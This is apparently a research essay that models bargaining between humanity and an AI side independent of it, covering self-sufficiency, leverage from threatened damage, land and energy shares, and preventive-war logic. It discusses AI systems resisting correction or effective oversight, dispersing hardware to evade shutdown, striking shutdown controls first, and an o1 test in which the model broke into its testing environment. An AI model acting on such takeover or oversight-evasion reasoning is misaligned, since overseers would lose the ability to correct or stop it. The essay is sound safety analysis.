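AI research is the sector where θ seems closest to rising above zero. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI systems can often complete very large programming tasks if the results are easy to check. In 2026, Cotra still thought that AI agents doing all AI research alone would probably get stuck within weeks. But Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years and would not have been totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached it. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more year after that.

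Automating research would not by itself make the AI side independent. If its systems could do all their own research but could not keep a power plant running, its output would still collapse without people. The input that is hardest to replace sets θ for the whole chain, and physical inputs seem to be the hardest to replace.

Cotra says companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots are not very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is their software, which could improve quickly. Lee puts more weight on their hardware. Human hands have dense touch sensors and fine control, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is uneconomic even if it can do the job. Lee gives the example of a delivery robot that worked well enough for its company to grow, but still hasn't spread everywhere, as it seemed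 ready to do six years ago. Even after a good prototype of a humanoid robot exists, Lee expects it would take 10 to 20 years to make hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones.

Their forecasts differ accordingly. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about a route that does not need humanoid robots. Cotra thinks highly intelligent systems might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny self-replicating machines, while Lee suspects that such technology could take decades.

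How self-sufficient AI systems are depends on what work they have taken over, as well as what work they are able to do. People could keep maintaining power plants after AI systems could do it, and θ would stay low as long as replacing those people would take time. Cotra doubts that people would keep such jobs for long, because AI companies and chip makers would work faster and save money by automating. Cotra thinks regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption by a couple of years at most.

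Human expertise could lose its value well before human manual labor does. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a phase in which manual workers wear cameras and microphones and AI systems advise them in real time, which could raise their productivity close to or above that of today's best workers. Lee agrees that an AI system could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. But Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, since somebody has to be present at each mine and each broken cable. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough if millions of robots did the rest, and adds that if so few were needed, an AI side could rely on a small group of coerced or willing people.

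### Land, electricity and permission

Humans can also withhold permission to build data centres. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Voters' concerns included electricity bills, land use and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also describes anger over pollution.

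The results of these votes show that ordinary people can still deny AI companies land and electricity while giving up almost nothing themselves. But those companies obey the law. Against an AI side prepared for open conflict, a vote would matter only as far as people could enforce it, for example if utility workers refused to connect a site that the AI side could not connect without them. Law therefore adds little leverage of its own once the AI side can do without the people who carry it out. Until then it can add a great deal, because it lets millions of people withhold something together without organising a strike.

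### What humans could destroy

Once the AI side no longer needed human help, only the threat of damage would give it a selfish reason to concede anything. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and power as the infrastructure an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide. Some of these might be enough to keep it going in one region. The paper's proposed responses escalate from isolating particular systems to shutting down power and production. In the worst cases, governments would accept catastrophic harm to their own populations to avoid something worse.

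Governments are not well prepared to do any of this. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and companies have no common framework for such incidents and no clear threshold for when one should trigger an emergency response. Containment might fail if AI systems gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed. In another RAND project, *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to establish who was behind it. Difficulty identifying the attacker would also weaken a threat to retaliate, since an AI side that expected to escape blame would have less reason to fear it.

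The most pessimistic assessment concerns an AI system that has already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also written for RAND, examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue system. Vermeer concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable or effective. The pulse and the shutdown would also severely damage services that people need, and the AI tools might themselves get out of control.

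Even so, γ could be above zero. Vermeer assumed a system that could survive without human maintainers, and left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, and attempts to deter or coerce the system. The study also asked whether humans could stop a rogue AI, but to win a concession they only need to be able to make refusing it worse for the AI than granting it.

The threat also has to be believable, and humans need much of what they could destroy to survive. Gruetzemacher warns that a loss of electrical power could affect life support for billions of people. Humans might have to endure the harm for a long time, because ending a shutdown early might achieve nothing if dormant copies of the AI system could restart. An AI side that expected humans to give in first would discount the threat.

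Gruetzemacher proposes making shutdowns easier to survive, with more resilient food and medicine supplies and backup power. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they expected the harm to be manageable, and an AI system planning a takeover would have to allow for that. These preparations would raise γ without any new means of attack, because humans could credibly threaten more of the damage they can already do.

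### Why the same damage buys less as AI output grows

Suppose the AI side no longer needs humans (θ = 1), humans could destroy 10 units of its output, and humans need 4% of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If output is proportional to resources, the AI side gives up 4% of its potential output by leaving humans that share.

| AI side's potential output | Loss humans could impose | γ | Cost of leaving humans 4% |
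|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 250 | 10 | 0.04 | 10 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 40 |

At an output of 100, the AI side would rather give up 4 units than lose 10. At 250 it is indifferent, and above that it does better to refuse and accept the damage. Humans can do as much harm in the last row as in the first, but the 4% share they want has grown from 4 units to 40. To keep that share at an output of 1,000, they would have to be able to destroy more than 40 units.

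Humans could offset this if they needed a smaller share as technology improved. In the last row, they could still get enough if they needed less than 1%. A fixed capacity for damage is therefore enough only while the share they need falls at least as fast as AI output rises.

Spreading hardware across more sites lowers γ even if output stays the same. If ten equal data centres produced everything and humans could disable two before losing a conflict, γ would be 0.2. If a hundred smaller ones produced the same total and humans could still disable only two, it would be 0.02. Spare capacity would lower it further, since the surviving sites could take over some of the lost work.

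Dispersal also makes the hardware harder to find. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), authorities could easily locate and shut off a rogue system that had reached only a few data centres, but tracking down many copies on personal computers could be effectively impossible. Personal computers are a poor substitute for data centres, however, so AI systems that retreated to them might survive but would lose much of their output.

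Adding more sites does not protect AI systems if all the sites rely on the same thing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that stopping one component stops the wider activity only if the others depend on it or humans can interrupt them too. A hundred data centres on one electricity grid could all fail together, so γ depends more on the number of independent power supplies and networks than on the number of data centres. The paper also argues that isolation boundaries, monitoring and shutdown procedures can keep even a widely distributed system under control.

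Most of what humans could do on Earth would not reach hardware in orbit or on the Moon. That hardware would probably need launches and spare parts from Earth at first, so moving it there could lower γ but leave the AI side dependent on whoever controlled the rockets and factories. That dependence would end once industry off Earth could maintain and expand itself.

### Who holds the leverage

Mohseni shows that humans as a whole can be indispensable even when no particular human is, because interchangeable suppliers undercut one another. Suppose two identical groups can each supply an input worth 50 to the AI side, and each would have 10 if it sold nothing. If one asks for 40, the other can win the sale by asking for 39, and they have reason to keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 10. If one group would have 10 without a sale and the other 15, the winner could get no more than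 15.

As the November votes illustrate, forty towns can refuse a data centre, but the developer needs only one to accept it. Towns that want the jobs and tax revenue may compete to offer easier terms. A national law could stop them from undercutting one another, and an international agreement could do the same for countries.

Workers whom AI systems can direct step by step would also have little bargaining power. One of the few engineers able to repair a particular machine can demand high pay, but someone who follows instructions through an earpiece competes with almost everyone able to do manual work. The AI side could therefore depend completely on human labour and still pay most workers very little.

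TSMC is in a much stronger position, because few companies can replace it. Proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres depend on the same kind of bottleneck. Mohseni accepts that such control preserves leverage, but points out that the leverage belongs to whoever controls the bottleneck. Everyone else has to rely on that group to share what it gains.

In Mohseni's worked example, an elite making up 5% of the population controls what the AI side depends on. The AI side has a bargaining power of 0.5, the elite 0.35 and everyone else 0.15. If bargaining fails, the elite loses 20% of its pre-AI wellbeing and everyone else loses 80% of theirs. The table shows how much weight the AI side would have to give human wellbeing (α, from 0 to 1) for each group to end up better off than before AI.

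| Group | Alignment needed at θ = 0.5 | Alignment needed at θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 0.81 | 0.96 |

The elite needs no goodwill from the AI side until θ passes about 0.92, when the AI side is almost independent, whereas everyone else already needs a great deal at θ = 0.5. The exact values of α depend on the units used for each side's payoff, so the contrast between the groups matters more than the figures.

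The contrast also depends on what Mohseni assumed about the two groups, so the example does not prove that most people would be so much weaker than the elite. If everyone else had the elite's bargaining power and lost as little when talks failed, they too would need no alignment at θ = 0.5. The result about interchangeable suppliers gives one reason to expect most people to have less bargaining power, but it does not address whether they would also lose four times as much in a conflict. Mohseni draws a comparison with states that depend little on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

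### Whether new tasks would keep humans necessary

The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Mohseni uses this case and that of a single-celled organism, which lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do their work, to argue that the weaker partner in a mutualism tends to disappear once the stronger one no longer needs it. Horses are an imperfect guide to what would happen to people, because they could not learn new trades, own land or threaten organised damage. Their decline shows what happens when a party is no longer needed and has no other leverage.

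People have repeatedly found new work after machines took over the old. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have modelled an economy in which new tasks for people can keep appearing as automation advances, and Mohseni accepts that the AI side might always depend on people in such an economy. Lee expects something similar in practice, with specialised robots doing 95% to 99% of a job and a person doing the rest, such as carrying parts to the machine or repairing it. If nothing could run without the person's share, θ would still be 0, even if that share were only 1%.

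Cotra's forecast implies the opposite, because systems that could learn any physical or scientific skill from little data would learn the new tasks too. Past experience cannot settle this, since no earlier machine could learn new work as readily as people do. Even if some tasks still required people, the AI side could redesign its production to avoid them. Lee mentions fitting machines with bigger knobs so that robots with clumsy hands could operate them. If such a redesign let the AI side manage without people but reduced its output by 5%, θ would be 0.95, and the people doing the last 1% of the work could together charge at most that 5%.

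## Whether a small share would be enough to live on

The bargaining models treat resources as a single quantity that two sides can split in any proportion. But people need particular resources to live, and a 1% share may be plenty of one and far too little of another.

### Land and energy today

Bangladesh has about 1,300 people per square kilometre, more than any other large country. If all 8.3 billion people lived at that density, they would occupy about 6.4 million square kilometres. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts the world's land at about 130 million square kilometres, excluding Antarctica and inland waters, so everyone would fit on just under 5% of it. That area includes farmland, because population density is calculated over all of a country's land. But much of Bangladesh is unusually fertile river delta, so 5% is closer to a minimum for survival than to a share that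 would preserve present living standards.

People use far more land than that now. FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) reports that crops and pastures covered 48 million square kilometres in 2023, about 37% of the world's land. Livestock account for most of this. Our World in Data reports that two-thirds of farmland is for grazing and that only half of all cropland grows food that people eat directly. That half is about 6% of the world's land. People could live on much less land by giving up meat and milk, though they would need some extra crops to replace them.

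Energy is much less scarce in principle. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of about 19 terawatts. Sunlight reaches the planet at about 174,000 terawatts, about 9,000 times as much.

AI systems use only a small share of the electricity that people produce. Data centres, including those that do no AI work, used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). That was 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours the world used, a total from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of demand.

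On these figures, humans would run short of land long before energy. A settlement that gave them 1% of each would entitle them to about 90 times the energy they use now, if they could capture it. It would also leave them living at more than 6,000 people per square kilometre, with no room for ordinary farming. They might use the spare energy to grow food indoors or trade it for land, but the AI systems would want land too, for solar panels, factories and data centres.

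### A small share of a much larger economy

A small fraction of a large enough economy could still make people rich. Barnett made this point in a comment under Leong's post, where he described humans living well on less than 1% of world income. He objected that the word "disempowerment" covers both that future and one in which AI systems keep people poor and oppressed. Dung replied that in his paper he had mainly meant oppression or extinction.

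The table shows total human income compared with today's, for different human shares and different amounts of growth.

| Human share of income | Economy 10 times today's | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

If humans received 1% of income, the economy would have to grow a hundredfold for them to be as rich as they are now. That would take about 156 years at 3% annual growth, or about 18 years at 30%. If their share fell to 1% before this growth happened, they would be much poorer in the meantime.

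In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a fuller case for optimism. They expect wages to collapse once machines can do all work, perhaps below what a person needs to survive, but they think people would live well on investments, rent and government payments. They point to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce, while citizens receive pensions of at least $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. They call a tenfold rise in output a very conservative guess. If American tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They concede that people who own almost nothing might starve, but consider this unlikely in rich democracies, which have spent a growing share of their income on welfare as they became richer.

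The case depends on ownership, not wages. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labour's share of income will probably approach zero, and leaves open whether wages would rise in absolute terms. Barnett and colleagues imagine thousands of robots working for each person, with people collecting the proceeds. But if an AI side with its own goals kept 99% of the output, the same tenfold growth would leave humans with a tenth of their present income. Qatari citizens can live off other people's work because their state decides who receives the money.

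Growth also does not create more land on Earth, so a rising income might not buy more of it. Suppose humans have 1% of all income and land accounts for 10% of all spending. Humans could rent 5% of the land by spending half their income on it, which is about enough for everyone to live at Bangladesh's population density. If demand from the AI side raised land's share to half of all spending, the same money would rent only 1%. Noah Smith, whose argument for well-paid human jobs depends on a limited supply of AI, grants a similar problem. Mohseni reports him as accepting that if energy can be turned into more computing, it could be profitable to starve humans in order to make more AI.

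### What a delay would cost the AI side

An AI side that wanted to expand into space would value Earth's resources most early on, when metal and power can go into factories that build more factories. Suppose its industry doubled every year and humans held a fixed amount of resources. Leaving humans 5% of Earth's resources would then delay the AI side by 27 days. Leaving them 37%, the share of land now used for farming, would delay it by about eight months.

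In the long run, AI systems might lose very little from such a delay. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI systems would then lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. So a system that cared mainly about next year might treat the concession as a 5% loss, while a patient one might treat the same concession as almost no loss.

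The notes describe what might happen after AI systems had seized nearly all power and humans had no leverage. Even a very weak motive to keep people alive could then be enough. It might not be enough if the systems were impatient, if they were racing one another and couldn't agree on a pause, or if they never acted on such a minor priority. Impatience could also help humans, because impatient systems would be more willing to accept deals before a takeover.

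AI systems with only a weak motive to preserve humans might also do very little for them. They could leave people in shelters while industry boiled the oceans, or preserve them only as software copies of their brains. Redwood Research puts the chance that AI systems would have at least a weak motive at perhaps 85%, while a commenter on the notes puts it at 10% to 15% at most. Both numbers are guesses, and even the higher one comes with an estimated 25% chance of human extinction after a takeover.

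### Why being cheap to keep may not be enough

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues against the idea that far more capable systems would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. If they surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up only about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't give him a reason to do it.

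The economic principle of comparative advantage does not guarantee that humans could earn the sunlight through trade. Under this principle, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But it does not follow that humans would produce more with the sunlight, by the AI side's standards, than the AI side could. Yudkowsky adds that the textbook version assumes both countries' workers go on existing. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the hay they ate.

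Arnault is an imperfect comparison because he would have to give money away, whereas the AI side would be letting humans keep something they already had. Taking it from them might use up resources. Under the removal-cost ceiling, an AI side that did not need humans would still leave Earth its sunlight if taking it used up more than 0.45 billionths of the AI side's output. That fraction is small, but the sunlight amounts to 174,000 terawatts, so humans would have to threaten a loss equal to about 9,000 times all the energy they use now.

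Yudkowsky also points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone. Growing their food would take far more sunlight, because crops capture only a little of it. An AI side that cared about people could still support them with a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and the size of the Solar System would hardly matter.

### How much the AI side would have to care

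Mohseni calculates how much weight the AI side would have to give human wellbeing if it were fully independent of people (θ = 1) and they could not harm it. That weight is its alignment, α, and the remaining 1 − α goes to its own output. As before, κ is its output per unit of resources, and n is the share humans need to be as well off as they were before AI. Their wellbeing with that share is b.

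If the AI side leaves humans a share h, it loses κh of output and humans gain some amount of wellbeing, u. The AI side prefers this to keeping everything only if:

α × u > (1 − α) × κh

Humans come out ahead of their old position only if h is more than n. Each extra unit of resources adds less wellbeing than the one before, so wellbeing per unit of resources is highest when the share is small. For any share above n, it can be no higher than b/n. Putting that best case into the inequality and rearranging gives the least alignment that could be enough:

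α ≥ κn / (κn + b)

In the earlier example with s = 3, humans need a third of the resources (n = 1/3) to match their pre-AI wellbeing of about 0.632. If κ is 100, leaving humans that share reduces the AI side's output by 33.3 units and gives humans 0.632 units of wellbeing. The AI side would have to value a unit of human wellbeing about 53 times as highly as a unit of its own output, which means an α of at least 0.981.

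| AI output per unit of resources (κ) | Least α under any bargaining rule | α needed if the AI side has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

The last column is higher because an AI side with all the bargaining power would choose the human share itself. It would raise that share until the benefit to humans of a further small increase, weighted as the AI side weights it, was less than the output lost. Humans reach their old position only if α is greater than κ/(κ + m), where m is the extra wellbeing per unit of resources that humans would gain from a small increase in their share at n. In this example, m is about 1.1.

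The individual values depend on the units. If Mohseni had counted AI output in units ten times as large, the value of 0.981 would have been 0.84. The values approach 1 as κ grows, whatever the units.

Extra resources elsewhere do not help, because the alignment required by the formula depends on the product κn, which is what the AI side could make with the resources humans need. If the total stock of resources grew a hundredfold while technology stayed the same, humans would need a hundredth of their former fraction, but the AI side could produce a hundred times as much with any given fraction. The product would not change, so the alignment required would not change either.

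An AI side might also care about a measure of human wellbeing that is only partly accurate. If the measure's accuracy is ψ, on a scale from 0 to 1, Mohseni shows that the AI side bargains as if its alignment were αψ/(1 − α + αψ). When α is 0.99 and ψ is 0.1, the effective alignment is about 0.91, which would be enough if κ is 10 but not if κ is 100.

### Whether AI goals could be satisfied

The alignment required approaches 1 only if the AI side's goals are *insatiable*. Mohseni calls a goal insatiable if the value of another unit of resources to the AI side, relative to its value to humans, grows without limit as the AI side becomes more capable. A goal is *satiable* if this ratio stays within some limit.

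Mohseni solved the model for the same 16,384 combinations of parameters with satiable goals, whose value did not grow with capability. None of the combinations then required an alignment (α) of at least 0.9, compared with 42% in the original runs with insatiable goals. In the 294 combinations that were worst for humans, with high AI independence, strong AI bargaining power and heavy human losses if talks failed, the median α required was 0.984 with insatiable goals and 0.511 with satiable ones.

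Diminishing returns alone would not make much difference. If the AI side's output grew with the square root of its resources, an AI side with κ = 100 and all the bargaining power would still need an α of about 0.982 in the example above, compared with 0.989. But if the AI side had no use for more than half of the resources, humans could keep their third without making it worse off, and any α above zero would be enough. Mohseni also accepts that an AI side able to get everything it wants without taking what humans have could leave them alone. Humans would then lose nothing if bargaining failed.

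Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that AI systems would stop at a few gigawatts of power. If a company's system escaped to the woods with a small solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another. A system without much ambition might still create an ambitious successor to serve it. And if training gave a system a jumble of many goals, at least one would probably have no upper limit.

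Yudkowsky also cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found another way into the testing system, started the program itself and had it print the answer. This shows persistence towards a goal with a clear end point, but it is not evidence that the model would have tried to get more once it had the answer.

The required alignment would also stop rising if human technology kept pace with the AI side's. Each unit of resources would then gain value for humans as fast as it did for the AI side, so the AI side's goals would count as satiable in Mohseni's sense even if it could always use more. For example, if κ rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 while the productivity of human-held resources rises from 3 to 30 to 300, the share humans need, n, falls from a third to a thirtieth to a three-hundredth, and κn stays at 3.33.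 The minimum α then stays at 0.84, or 0.90 if the AI side has all the bargaining power.

Human needs probably could not keep shrinking that fast. Mohseni argues that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use any amount of resources. On a three-hundredth of the world's land, people would live at about 19,000 per square kilometre, roughly the density of Paris, and would also have to grow their food there.

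### The power to correct AI systems

People could have plenty of land and energy and still have no control over their future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes this as a likely result if AI development continues on its current path and soon produces artificial general intelligence. Humans would never regain power, but they would live as well as modest resources allowed if AI systems valued human welfare at least slightly.

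The AI side would lose little by allowing some kinds of autonomy. For example, it might not object if people ran their own schools and courts. It would have more reason to object if they could build new AI systems, since one of those could become a rival. A power to shut down, retrain or overrule existing systems would threaten its goals directly, however many resources it had to spare.

Mohseni models this power separately from resources. Human wellbeing depends partly on consumption and partly on control, and c is the weight on control. If humans have full control, they correct the AI side with probability ρ, and a correction costs it everything it would have achieved. Let g be the value of that achievement, which cannot exceed 1 because the goal is satiable. Granting full control costs the AI side (1 − α)ρg by its own weighting, and the benefit to humans is worth αc to it. If it has all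 the bargaining power, it therefore grants control only if:

α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c)

Suppose control makes up 30% of human wellbeing (c = 0.3), the AI side expects to achieve 90% of what it wants (g = 0.9), and humans with full control would correct it half the time (ρ = 0.5). The AI side would then need an α of at least 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. This threshold doesn't rise with capability, and because g cannot exceed 1, it could never be more than 0.625 with these values of c and ρ.

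The α required rises as correction becomes more likely, from 0.23 if humans would correct the AI side only a tenth of the time to 0.75 if they would always do so. An AI side that cared moderately about people might therefore accept weak oversight but resist effective oversight.

In Mohseni's model, every correction is a pure loss to the AI side's own goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Mohseni quotes, argues that a machine would defer to human control if it aimed to satisfy human preferences but was unsure what they were. Such a machine could learn from being corrected. But it would already have the concern for humans that the formula requires, so Russell's argument does not apply to an AI side that lacks this concern.

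The result also assumes that no increase in consumption could make up for losing all control. If consumption adds to wellbeing in the same way as in Mohseni's main model, this holds only when c is more than about 0.27. People who cared less about control than that could, if they were rich enough, be better off than they were before AI, even with no power to correct it. Mohseni agrees with Barnett that people who care only about consumption would need few resources to be satisfied, and that an AI side with limited goals would have little reason to harm them.

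## How the share falls as AI systems grow stronger

The AI side's chance of winning a conflict could keep rising after a settlement, whatever its terms, as long as someone kept developing better chips and training methods. Economists call such a shift exogenous because it comes from outside the bargain rather than from the concessions.

The table shows the limits on the human share as the AI side's odds improve, if a conflict would destroy a fifth of the resources (d = 0.2).

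| Chance that the AI side wins (w) | Least humans accept | Most the AI side concedes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Each 0.05 increase in w lowers both limits by 0.04. The range between them stays 0.2 wide, so in every row the two sides can find terms that both prefer to fighting.

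Suppose humans and the AI side start with an equal split. The AI side has no reason to reopen it until w passes 0.625, because below that, fighting is worth less to it than the 0.5 it already holds. When w reaches 0.65, fighting is worth 0.52 to the AI side, so it can credibly demand another 0.02. Humans concede because they would keep 0.48 and could expect only 0.28 from fighting. When w reaches 0.70, they give up another 0.04 for the same reason. By the time the AI side is certain to win, humans hold 0.2. Each concession left them better off than fighting would have, but together the concessions took three-fifths of their original share.

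That path is also the mildest, because the AI side asks only for what it could gain by fighting. Humans would end with nothing if the AI side had enough bargaining power to push them to the lower limit each time.

### Why humans might fight early

Humans who could see where this path led would expect 0.4 of the resources for ever if they fought while the odds were even, but eventually at most 0.2 for ever if they kept settling. Patient humans would therefore rather fight at the start, even though each settlement would look better than fighting at the time it was made. The table thus supports two rival predictions, peaceful erosion and early resistance.

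The AI side would also lose from an early war, but it faces a commitment problem because humans could not believe its promise not to exploit its future strength.

Powell works out how large a shift has to be to cause a war in this way. Suppose the resources produce one unit of output in every period, and w rises by Δ after the first period and then stays where it is. With a discount factor of β, an income of x in every period is worth x/(1 − β). If humans fight in the first period, they can expect:

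(1 − w)(1 − d) / (1 − β)

If they do not fight, the most they can have in the first period is everything, which is 1. From then on the AI side could get (w + Δ)(1 − d) by fighting, and it will not accept less. Peace is therefore worth at most this much to humans:

1 + β[1 − (w + Δ)(1 − d)] / (1 − β)

Humans fight if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − β turns the first-period income into 1 − β, which shrinks to nothing as humans become more patient. For very patient humans the comparison becomes:

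(1 − w)(1 − d) > 1 − (w + Δ)(1 − d)

This simplifies to:

Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is how much more the AI side could get by fighting after the shift, and the right side is what peace saves. The original odds don't affect this comparison, so only the size of the jump matters. With d = 0.2, patient humans fight if they expect w to jump by more than 0.25. If w were about to rise from 0.5 to 0.8, they could expect 0.4 from fighting now but at most 0.36 later. If w were about to rise only to 0.7, they could get up to 0.44 later, so a settlement could hold.

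The AI side could not avoid this war by compensating humans in advance. The most it can hand over in one period is that period's output, which cannot make up for a loss in every later period. Humans also hold nearly everything already, so the AI side would have little to add.

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, finds the same obstacle in models of coups and civil wars. In one of them, by Acemoglu and James Robinson, the rich can threaten a coup only during an economic crisis. A government of the poor would like to buy them off with years of low taxes, but it will have no reason to keep taxes low once the crisis ends and the threat disappears. The rich therefore launch the coup while they can. Humans facing a stronger AI side would be in a similar position, except that they might never regain their strength once they lost it.

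The condition also covers surprise attacks. Suppose the AI side would win with a probability of 0.65 if it struck first and 0.35 if humans did. With d = 0.2, each side could expect 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 from striking first, so together they would demand 1.04 times what is available. A side that keeps negotiating gives the other a chance to attack, which has the same effect as a sudden jump in the odds. At this value of d, no division is safe once striking first raises a side's probability of winning by more than 0.25 compared with being attacked first. The advantage could be large between humans and AI systems, since a cyberattack on shutdown controls and a raid on data centres would both work best without warning.

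### Why a slow decline can have the same effect

In the table w rises by only 0.05 at a time, far less than 0.25, so no single step meets Powell's condition for war. Even so, an AI side might provoke humans by growing stronger gradually. The political scientist Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, because a party that looks far enough ahead responds to the whole decline, however small each step is.

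In the example, humans would do better to fight at once than to accept a deal only if they were patient enough. Suppose w rises steadily from 0.5 to 1 over T years. The best offer the AI side could be expected to honour would leave humans everything until the rise ends and 0.2 from then on. Averaged over time, with later years discounted, that offer is worth 1 − 0.8β^T a year to humans. Fighting at once is worth 0.4 a year, so it is better for them whenever β^T is more than 0.75.

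| Years for w to rise from 0.5 to 1 | Annual discount factor above which humans do better to fight at once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.944 |
| 10 | 0.972 |
| 50 | 0.994 |

A discount factor of 0.972 means valuing next year's income about 3% less than this year's, which is ordinary patience. A ten-year shift could therefore provoke a war, while a fifty-year shift would give a reason to fight only to people who cared almost as much about the distant future as about the present. If AI progress doubled in speed and the ten-year shift took five, people who discount the future by 5% a year would also have reason to fight.

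### Which conditions favour erosion and which favour resistance

How much a war would destroy matters most. If the AI side's chance of winning, w, will rise from 0.5 to 1, even perfectly patient humans gain from fighting early only if war would destroy less than a third of the resources. If it would destroy 40% (d = 0.4), fighting early would give humans an expected share of 0.3, while the AI side might concede as much as 0.4 even when it was certain to win. When war would be very destructive, the human share is therefore more likely to shrink peacefully, and humans also keep more in the end.

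Delay also makes it easier for the human share to erode. At d = 0.2, humans who wait until w reaches 0.75 can expect only 0.2 from fighting, which is also the most they could keep once the AI side was certain to win. After w passes 0.75, they would have no reason to resist if they expected to keep the full 0.2, though they might still resist if they expected much less.

Goldstein draws on the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that the motive for a preventive war is much weaker when the rising power is unlikely to overtake the leading one. A rising power that profits from trade under the existing terms may also have less reason to demand new ones. Goldstein gives two examples of states that acted before a rival could grow stronger: Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia's rise. These cases show that governments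 sometimes reason as the model assumes, but not how often, since a list of wars leaves out peaceful shifts in power, such as the United States overtaking Britain. The Israeli raid was also a single strike on one building, and a war against AI systems in data centres around the world would be far more expensive.

Humans might instead spend resources to keep the odds from shifting, for example by keeping people in jobs that AI systems could do, or by maintaining the means to shut the systems down. Powell points out that such spending can become a reason for war. Suppose humans could hold w at 0.5 and keep 0.6 of the resources, but guarding that position used up 0.25 every year. They would have 0.35 left, less than the 0.4 they could expect from fighting. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that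 an indefinite cost of deterrence could drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". The United States kept paying for deterrence and never launched such a war.

The people who make the decision may also have their own reasons to fight. In another of Powell's models, a government controls most of a country's resources while it is in office. Suppose a government would have 80% of the human share in office and 20% out of it. It would be certain to stay in office if it fought the AI side and won, but would have only an even chance of staying if it made a concession. If the odds of victory are even and war would destroy 20% of the resources, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the government. A peaceful human share of h is worth 0.5h to it, so it would refuse anything below 0.64, while the AI side would concede no more than 0.6. The government would therefore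 go to war even though humans as a whole would prefer to settle. If voters instead punished leaders for fighting and rewarded them for cheap AI services, leaders would tend to concede more than was good for humans as a whole.

### How fast the odds might move

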